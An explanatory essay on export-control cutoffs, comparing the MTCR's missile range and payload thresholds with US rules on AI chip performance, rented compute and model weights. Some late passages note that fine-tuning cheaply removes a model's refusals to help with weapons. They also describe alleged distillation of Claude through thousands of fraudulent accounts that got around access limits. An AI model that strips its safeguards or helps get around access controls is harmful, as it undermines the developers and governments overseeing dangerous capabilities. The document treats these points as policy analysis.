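Li's interceptor falls under Item 19, the part of Category II that covers complete rockets and drones outside Category I with a range of at least 300 km. Item 19 has no minimum payload. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter on this item from a handbook to the Annex, explains that this is because chemical and biological weapons have no minimum weight, unlike nuclear weapons, which need enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction.

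One entry in Item 19 controls drones by their function rather than their range or payload. It covers drones that have a system for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol and can either fly themselves or be controlled by an operator from beyond the range of direct vision. That description also fits agricultural equipment, and the MTCR Annex itself gives pesticides for crop dusting as an example of an aerosol. Model aircraft for recreation and competition are exempt.

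Major parts have a lower tier too. Item 20 covers rocket motors with a total impulse from 841,000 newton-seconds up to the Category I cutoff of 1.1 million. A manufacturer still needs a licence to export a motor slightly too weak for Category I.

Item 19 does the same for complete missiles. A missile that carries 500 kg for 280 km falls short of Category I, but with a lighter payload it would almost certainly fly farther than 300 km, which puts it in Category II. Its exporter doesn't face the strong presumption of denial but still has to apply for permission. A missile that can't reach 300 km with any payload is in neither category, so only the rule about the buyer's intent applies to it.

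### Missiles designed to the limit

Manufacturers have had decades to design around the cutoff. China first offered its M20 ballistic missile for sale in 2011, and CSIS's *DF-12 / M20* lists an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, both slightly under the MTCR figures. China's own forces use a version, the DF-12, whose range may exceed 420 km. Russia's Iskander also has an export model that stays under the cutoff and a domestic model that flies much farther.

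Cruise missiles show a similar gap. Quwa's *Pakistani Munitions* gives a range of 280 km for the CM-302, which China exports to Pakistan, and 460 to 500 km for the YJ-12, the Chinese forces' versions of the same missile. If China designed these exports around the MTCR figures, as both accounts suggest, the cutoff has influenced a supplier that never joined the MTCR. American chip designers later designed chips around the US performance cutoffs in much the same way.

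If an export missile has a shorter advertised range than the domestic version, that doesn't prove evasion. A brochure can't show whether the difference comes from hardware or software. If the export model has a smaller engine or less room for fuel, it is a less capable missile. If the two models are physically identical and the exporter has only set a shorter limit in software, that limit doesn't count under the Annex definition, and the export model has the same range as the domestic one.

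Measurement error makes this harder. An advertised range of 280 km is about 7% below its cutoff, and a payload of 480 kg is 4% below its own. An outside analyst working from incomplete data, as Li was, could easily be wrong by more than that. The MTCR has no rule on whether to treat a missile as above or below the cutoffs when the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

### Writing a measuring rule for other technologies

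Drafters in another field could borrow most of the range definition. Officials would use the highest figure the item's design allows under conditions written into the rule, and disregard any limit set by the seller that the buyer could remove. The rule should also state whether an upgrade counts, since the Americans gave two different answers on the same day in 1994.

A rule needs to specify its test conditions from the start, because exporters and their governments will otherwise choose the ones that suit them. The same applies to any number that drafters add later. In 2018, the United States proposed putting certain drones below a maximum speed in Category II and included a method for determining that speed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* notes that the Annex had no such method.

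Measuring what a missile could do is practical because engineers can calculate its maximum capability from the design before export. They can calculate a chip's peak speed in a similar way. An AI model is harder to assess because users may find ways to get better results from it long after they receive the weights, and no test conditions written at the time of export could cover all of those ways.

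Drafters also have to decide how to treat the rest of the trade-off curve between range and payload. The Category I test checks only one point on that curve. This is enough to stop a seller from avoiding the test by declaring a convenient combination, but it gives little information about performance at other points. Li's interceptor, for example, has a range of 2,500 km with a light payload. The MTCR covers such missiles in a lower tier with looser controls. Drafters could instead set different limits for different combinations, but this would make the rule more complicated.

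Finally, drafters should assume that suppliers will sell products just under any cutoff, and ask whether exports at, say, 95% of it would be acceptable. The MTCR figures do badly on this test because a missile that carries 480 kg could deliver the lightest warheads Livermore expected. A cutoff of 400 kg would have allowed for both the error in the estimate and the habits of missile designers, but it would also have put more missiles in the stricter tier.

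## Setting a performance cutoff for AI chips and data centres

Deciding which speed to measure is the hard part of setting a cutoff for chips. An AI chip does arithmetic, reads from memory and exchanges data with other chips, and it can be slow at one of these and fast at the others. BIS has changed the combination it measures several times since 2022, usually after Nvidia designed a chip for China that was slow only where the rule required it. In November 2026 the agency also began counting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

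### How to calculate TPP

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The legal definition counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It then doubles the count because each step contains two operations. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

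The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same score. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2023) explains that exporters calculate the score for every bit length and use the highest, so a seller can't lower it by declaring a convenient bit length, much as a missile maker can't escape the MTCR by declaring a convenient payload.

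The definition also bases TPP on a chip's ordinary speed, not its speed in a mode that skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's brochures often give the speed for that mode, which is twice as high. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, Kendler, then a senior Commerce Department official, credits an industry advisory committee with helping to make the definition more precise.

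Combining small chips on one circuit board doesn't help the seller avoid the cutoff either. CSET notes that exporters have had to calculate the score for the whole board since the first rule in 2022.

### The A800 and the H800

The October 2022 rule set one cutoff for TPP, at 4,800, and another for the speed of a chip's link to other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had sent notices to Nvidia and AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), so the companies had some warning.

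A chip needed a licence only if it reached both figures, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two speeds, and it chose the connection speed. The A800, which Nvidia offered in China from late 2022, was an A100 with its connection cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023 as an H100 with its connection cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both chips kept the full arithmetic speed that AI training uses.

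Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the entry as covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. A software limit on that rate would therefore not have exempted a chip if the buyer could reprogram the chip to remove it.

A slow link between chips hinders training because the chips divide up the work, must keep exchanging results, and are idle while they wait for data. But engineers can rearrange the work so that the chips exchange less, or calculate while they wait. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with the language model described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. The model was competitive with leading American models of the time.

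The 2022 cutoff therefore did not account for how much training a buyer could do with many fast but poorly connected chips. CSET quotes BIS's conclusion that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and kept the arithmetic cutoff of 4,800, so the A800 and H800 needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a way to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

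Density can identify a chip made with advanced technology even if the chip is small. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Suppose a manufacturer split the design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of only 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0 because its TPP and area would both be a third of the original.

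Density alone would catch too much, including tiny chips that nobody uses for AI, so BIS combined it with a minimum TPP of 1,600. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily sets out the resulting cutoffs, which for chips designed or marketed for data centres are:

| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence requirement | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence requirement | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
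| Lighter requirement | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lighter requirement | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Under the lighter requirement, an exporter to China had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipment. Exporters to most other countries needed no licence. The arrangement resembles the MTCR's two categories.

The density figure of 5.92 is about 2% below the A100's. The older V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of only about 2.5, so no line of the table covers it. BIS seems to have fitted the new cutoffs around existing products, as it did in 2022. CSET suggests that BIS wanted to cover weaker data-centre chips without catching discontinued ones or gaming chips.

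The rule includes the words "designed or marketed" because of gaming chips. A chip outside the data-centre class never needs a full licence, however fast it is, and falls under the lighter requirement only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip exceeds that figure, and the company soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

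Unlike the MTCR, this test relies partly on what the seller says about the product, but that may be a reasonable concession. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that top gaming chips are not dramatically worse at AI work than data-centre chips, but that too few exist for anyone to stockpile them on a large scale without attracting attention.

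Chip factories have more trouble applying the cutoffs than exporters do, because they receive a design file from the customer and, according to CSET, have no technology for screening it for TPP or density. BIS therefore gave factories a cruder test. They must ask further questions if the finished product will have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion).

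A later rule required factories to presume that certain advanced chips are above the cutoff until someone shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS reduced the ways to overcome this presumption in November 2026. The MTCR has no such presumption for missiles.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the new cutoffs. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and the lighter requirement could begin at 2,400. The H20 uses the H100's large piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Making the chip slower without making it smaller lowered its density to 2.9, below the other relevant cutoff of 3.2.

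But Nvidia had no reason to slow the chip's memory, because the 2023 rule did not measure it. The speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications for the fastest versions of each chip, and the TPP figures are calculated from them. The link speed covers only the direct connection to other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
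| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, and it matters most for inference. To generate each word or part of a word, the chip has to read all the weights of a standard language model. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read those weights about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can be faster for a single user. At 57 reads per second, the H20 has to perform about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of its 8-bit peak.

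The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. A chip can then use each weight for several answers every time it reads that weight, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and the H100 is much faster at arithmetic. The H20 is also poor for conventional training, since it takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. However, developers increasingly train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a chip that is good at inference can also contribute to training.

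The 2023 cutoff did not cover memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and purchase commitments, which gives some idea of how much business the gap had allowed. The government imposed the restriction through a notice to Nvidia and left the published cutoffs unchanged. Within four months it was approving H20 sales again.

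### The ceiling for H200-class chips

The January 2026 policy introduced a different kind of cutoff, which limits what officials might approve for China. Chips above the 2023 cutoffs still need a licence, but an exporter can get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips that exceed either limit still face a presumption of denial. The TPP limit is more than four times the score at which a licence is required.

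The Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory, and it passes easily. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The TPP ceiling is less than 1% above the MI325X's score, so officials again appear to have taken the number from a product. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, so it exceeds both limits.

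The policy caps memory bandwidth but not link speed, and memory that a chip reaches through its link to other devices counts towards link speed, not memory bandwidth. In principle, a designer could give a chip more memory bandwidth than the cap allows by moving some of the memory to the other end of the link. The exporter must report the link speed, so officials could still refuse the licence.

Two other conditions would make it difficult to design a new chip to fit the ceilings. The policy applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. It also limits a product's total TPP shipped to China to 50% of the total shipped to American customers. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

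Missile exporters could use a similar condition. An export missile with a range of 280 km would look less like an evasion if the seller's own forces had bought the same missile in larger numbers.

The policy also requires an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to confirm the chips' speeds before each shipment, although it can test a sample instead of every chip. This is practical because a chip's performance, unlike a missile's range, is easy to measure on a bench.

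### Smuggling and legal access after 2023

Aarne and Petrie write that the October 2023 definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. If they are right, BIS had found a workable way to measure chips, and its remaining problem was enforcement. But they make this claim in one sentence of a report about security hardware, relying on two other works.

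This fairly describes what happened to the A800 and H800. From November 2023, shipping either chip to China required a licence that BIS would probably refuse, and Nvidia found no other way to sell chips with that much arithmetic speed there. A Chinese company that wanted an H100 on its own premises had to get it illegally.

The exception is the H20, which Nvidia sold lawfully under the 2023 cutoffs for more than a year and which was better than the H100 at some inference work. The 2023 definition did not restrict the H20, so the US government was doing so by the time Aarne and Petrie published their report in April 2025.

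Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. A cloud provider in a third country could buy H100s and rent them out over the internet. CSET pointed out in 2023 that the new rule did not prevent this. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power remotely was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated that position in 2014. Wiley concludes that American export controls did not prohibit such rentals before November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's current claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements as contestable.

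There is reason to suspect smuggling. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have gone to China. In November 2026, BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for their diversion risk. None of this shows that smugglers supplied more computing power than cloud providers did. Under the 2023 definition, chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the link between chips, but legal alternatives remained.

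### Counting rented computing power

The rule of 19 November 2026 extends the controls on chip shipments to the chips' later use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) includes a welcome for the rule from the House committee's Republican chair and refers to loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

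An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China, and their foreign subsidiaries. Officials review applications case by case.

The Diffusion Rule had already used this unit. Exporters using certain exemptions had to notify BIS before shipping chips with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000 or more, which is about 200 H100s, according to a note on the legal news site JD Supra. That provision counted chips being shipped to a buyer, whereas the new rule counts the chips that a customer can use.

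The licensing obligation continues after the chips are sold. Suppose a data centre in another country buys chips for local customers and later offers a large share of them to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, this change of use needs a licence even if the current owner took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

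The rule still applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. It therefore does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting chips that have never left the United States.

### What 12,000,000 aggregate TPP can do

An H100 scores about 15,824, so a data centre can offer up to 758 of them without exceeding the cutoff of 12,000,000. The largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

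To see what 758 chips could train, assume that each performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, that training achieves 40% of the peak on average, and that the chips run all year without a break:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is close to the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. At the same rate, the chips would need a little over two years to match Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

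The 40% is the least certain assumption. DeepSeek's published figures imply that its H800s averaged about 35% of their 16-bit peak, which would lower the annual total to 8.3 × 10²⁴. Allowing for repairs and failed runs would lower it further.

Using shorter numbers could raise the number of operations. The H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did much of its training in 8 bits. If a developer achieved 40% of the 8-bit peak, the same chips would perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Their TPP would not change, because TPP multiplies the rate of operations by their bit length. Converting between a chip cutoff in TPP and a model cutoff in operations therefore requires stating the bit length.

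About 333 of the newer B200s would reach an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, and they would together perform as many 16-bit operations per second as the 758 H100s. A cutoff in aggregate TPP therefore doesn't become looser when Nvidia releases a faster chip, as a limit on the number of chips would. It can still become outdated as developers learn to do more with each operation.

The cutoff is low enough that renting chips for the largest training runs requires a licence, but developers willing to wait can still do some useful runs without one. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so renting them all together would now require a licence. With 758 of them, which would fall below the cutoff, the company could have used the same number of chip-hours in about five months.

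TPP measures a rate and doesn't account for how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets as much computing as one that rents 8,400 for a month, but only the second exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. BIS could have limited TPP multiplied by hours, using the records that cloud providers already keep for billing. That would measure total computing better, although it would also restrict customers who run a modest service for a long time.

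### Linked sites and recommender systems

An operator could try to stay below the cutoff by splitting its chips among several sites. A site with 400 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 6.3 million, and two such sites have about 12.7 million. The rule therefore counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

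Such links are already a commercial product. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centres 83 km apart by optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. The seller says power, land and building permits are hard to get for a single large site. A rule that counted each building separately would have become easier to avoid as more companies built this way.

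A customer can still rent from unrelated providers whose data centres are not linked. Five providers could each supply 700 H100s, 3,500 in total, without any of them exceeding the cutoff. Splitting the chips this way makes it much harder to train one large model, because the sites have to exchange results over slower connections. It hinders inference far less, because each site can run its own copy of the model and answer a share of the requests, so the cutoff controls training better than use.

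Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, the rule would have applied to many Chinese retailers and social media companies that rent a lot of computing power abroad for ordinary business.

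But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, and some companies develop both. A customer could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos, then switch some of them to training a language model by changing the software. The switch would require a licence if it took the non-exempt use above 12,000,000 TPP, but enforcement would depend on someone noticing it. The data centre's operator can see how much power the chips draw and how they communicate, which may help distinguish the two uses, but many operators promise not to inspect customers' programs.

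Under this exemption, BIS accepts a declared purpose, whereas the MTCR would apply only a capability test. BIS could have limited the risk by capping the exempt capacity or by requiring customers to keep recommender systems on separate machines that the operator can audit.

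## Setting a cutoff for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the only numerical export control the United States has written for model weights. BIS added it to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Exporters never had to comply with it, so there is a detailed text but no record of how it worked in practice.

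In the code 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Ordinary technology entries fit AI models badly. SIPRI explains that they apply only to information "required" for a listed product to reach its controlled performance, and a general-purpose model is seldom required for any particular product. BIS avoided this problem by listing weights separately.

### How the entry counted operations

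The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explains why the agency chose to control weights. Developers often publish a model's design, and competitors can sometimes reconstruct it, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

BIS gave two reasons for starting at 10²⁶ operations. First, weights trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so a lower cutoff would have achieved little. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The second reason is the closest counterpart to Livermore's estimate of a warhead's weight, but BIS published no test results or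 calculations to support it, so outsiders could not dispute the steps behind it.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the cutoff as roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model would have needed a licence.

A technical note explained how to count training operations, using the usual estimate of six per weight for each piece of training data. Two of the six run the data through the model, and four work out how to adjust the weights. Developers had to count the operations in any later training, but not those used to collect and curate the data.

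Initial training of a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion fragments of text takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the cutoff. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to teach the model to follow instructions and write code, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the weights need a licence. The note doesn't mention bit length, so an 8-bit operation apparently counted as much as a 16-bit one, although it counts half as much in a chip's TPP.

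### Published weights and the rising cutoff

The entry did not apply to published weights, however much computation had gone into them, because US export rules exclude published information in general.

BIS also had to decide what happens when a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and keeps the result private. Such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (The preamble to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list entry itself has 2.5.)

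Law firms disagree about what the 25% is a share of. Perkins Coie treats it as a share of the total training operations, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* treats it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The second reading is closer to the text, which refers to a note about that model.

That note contained the most unusual part of the entry, an exemption for some closed models. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the effective cutoff would rise from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶.

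The note added that this number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If researchers later published a method that could match the same open-weight model with only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff would stay at 2 × 10²⁶. This gave exporters some certainty, since a model that was exempt one month would not need a licence the next. But it also meant the cutoff could only rise, and anyone in the world could raise it by publishing a strong enough model. The MTCR has no comparable provision, and its members did not raise the 500 kg figure when outsiders sold larger missiles.

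The exemption could also cover closed models more powerful than the best open-weight model. BIS described it as covering less powerful ones, but the note compared training operations, not power. In the example above, a company with secret methods twice as efficient as the published ones could use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that was better than any open-weight model and still exempt. BIS knew such methods existed, because it gave them as one reason closed models were ahead.

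An exporter also could not look up the number. It describes a training run that may never have happened, so someone has to estimate it. The rule let exporters rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to classify the model.

### Cloud providers and foreign data centres

Many developers rent the chips they train on. When training ends, the cloud provider hands the customer the finished weights, and if the customer has a foreign parent company, the weights may soon leave the country.

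BIS dealt with this through a "red flag", an official warning sign that obliges a company to ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag, number 28, applied to providers that helped train a model above the cutoff for a company headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries. The provider had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked being treated as an accomplice to an illegal export.

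This duty to inquire did not ban the training. The conditions on the chips were stricter. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI laws, includes the certificate that buyers of advanced chips had to sign to use the main licence exemption. Buyers promised not to rent out the chips for training such models for customers outside the partner countries. Large data centre operators with advance approval accepted a similar condition, but they could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training.

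The entry also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips. BIS adapted a legal test for the products of foreign factories, treating the data centre as the plant and its chips and servers as "major components". The weights remained covered even if a company later fine-tuned or compressed them on other equipment.

### Two years on the books

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which remained in the regulations.

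Removing it took another 18 months. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule on 26 February 2026 that was listed as rescinding parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the 2025 announcement that the framework would not be enforced. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

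BIS finally deleted entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026. It kept some other parts of the Diffusion Rule, all of which concern hardware. Morrison Foerster notes that these include the worldwide reach of the agency's controls on foreign-made chips.

### What copying does to a licence

An export licence for one set of model weights gives the buyer as many copies as it can store, and every copy works as well as the original. A licence for ten missiles gives the buyer only ten, each of which can be fired once.

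Copying is also fast. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 minutes. BIS gave this as a reason to presume denial for most foreign companies. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and stopping further copies would be difficult.

A licensing official therefore learns very little from the number of items on the application and needs to know how well the recipient can guard the file. The Diffusion Rule required approved recipients to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow interface that the operator had reviewed for security. For a one-terabyte model,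 that speed is about 63 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends out text much faster than that, so a speed limit alone could not protect its weights.

The MTCR Guidelines address part of the problem. Before a government approves an export that could help deliver weapons of mass destruction, it must obtain assurances that the recipient will not modify or replicate the item without consent. The recipient's government must also promise not to pass on the item, any replicas or any derivatives. These terms suit model weights surprisingly well, but copying a file leaves much less to notice than replicating a missile, which requires a factory that foreign intelligence agencies have a fair chance of detecting.

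End-use checks run into the same difficulty. An inspector can count the missiles in a store and compare the total with the sales contract, but finding a set of weights on the right server does not show whether there is another copy elsewhere. The check would have to monitor access records, outgoing data and the people with permission to open the file continuously, because a single lapse could allow someone to copy the weights.

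Recalling model weights is harder still. A government that regrets a missile sale can withhold spare parts and technicians, or press the buyer to return the missiles. Weights need no maintenance, and a buyer who returns or deletes them may have kept a copy. The supplier can stop providing updates, which matters if newer models soon overtake the old one, but the old model remains as dangerous as it was. The main remaining physical constraint is the chips needed to run it. A buyer or thief without enough chips can run the model only slowly or for a few users, so chip controls still have some effect after controls on weights fail.

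Further training can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Under the MTCR's principle of inherent capability, officials would disregard any limit that the buyer could remove. They would therefore judge a model without its safeguards, even if none of the developer's customers ever uses it that way. A cutoff based on the number of training operations does this automatically, because adding safeguards barely changes the count.

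### Technical data in the missile regime

Model weights are closer to the technical data for building a missile than to the missile itself. The MTCR Annex controls such data, which, like weights, anyone can copy and email. Comparing weights only with finished missiles would make the weights look more novel than they are.

Customs officers have nothing to inspect, so authorities depend on exporters to control access to their own files. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

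Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Entry 4E091 exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and its partner countries. Without that exemption, an AI company would have needed licences for some of its own researchers.

Stolen weights are more immediately useful than stolen missile data, because a country needs only computers and people who can operate them to use the weights. A country with the drawings for a rocket motor still needs special materials, machine tools and experienced engineers. The Annex lists many of those materials and machines separately, so each purchase gives a supplier government another chance to refuse.

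In other ways, weights are easier to protect. Missile know-how is spread among thousands of engineers and small suppliers, whereas very few companies have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and those that keep their weights private have strong commercial reasons to do so. Weights are also harder to move unnoticed than a set of drawings that fits in an email, because a terabyte leaving a secure server should be noticeable if somebody is monitoring the traffic. The SIPRI account suggests that enforcement works best where the exporter knows the rules and controls access, and a handful of large AI developers could meet both conditions.

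### Access without the weights

A foreign user doesn't need the weights to benefit from a model. Most people use AI through a website or a programming interface (API). They send a question over the internet, the developer's chips run the model, and only the answer comes back.

BIS deliberately left this route open. It placed no new restrictions on APIs and allowed approved data centres abroad to rent out chips for running models. It said it would prohibit these services abroad only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. It aimed to let the rest of the world use the best American models while keeping the weights in secure facilities.

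A country that wants a satellite in orbit can pay for a launch on someone else's rocket without taking possession of it. The launch provider can inspect the cargo and refuse the next booking. Similarly, an AI developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights can block a dangerous request, keep records and close an account. It can do none of these once the customer has the weights.

But a satellite owner doesn't learn to build rockets from a launch, whereas a customer can use a model's answers to train another model. In this process, called distillation, the developer of the new model (the "student") sends many questions to the existing model (the "teacher") and trains the student to produce similar answers. The student can pick up skills that were expensive for the teacher's developer to create, such as working through a mathematical problem step by step. It won't become a copy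 of the teacher, because it learns mainly from the kinds of questions its developer thought to ask. Its developer also still needs chips to train it.

### Counting the teacher's training

Under entry 4E091, if more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

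Suppose a student takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and generating its data takes another 10²⁴. The teacher took 9 × 10²⁵.

| Share of training on the teacher's unpublished answers | Teacher's weights | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Closed | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 15% | Open | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 15% | Closed | 1.11 × 10²⁶ |

Only the student model in the last row exceeds the cutoff. The rule was a sensible attempt to count the computation behind a model's abilities, wherever it took place. It would have stopped a company from freely exporting a smaller model distilled from its own controlled one.

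It would have missed the distillation that American AI companies alleged in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and getting around access restrictions.

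DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation of this kind in 2025. Its researchers said they had not deliberately trained their base model on answers from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages they collected contained many such answers. This is plausible, because the internet contains a lot of chatbot-written text. The explanation doesn't address Anthropic's later claim, which is based on account records that outsiders can't examine.

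In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge. Kratsios promised to share information about these campaigns with American companies, but the US government relied on the companies to defend their own services and did not create a licence requirement.

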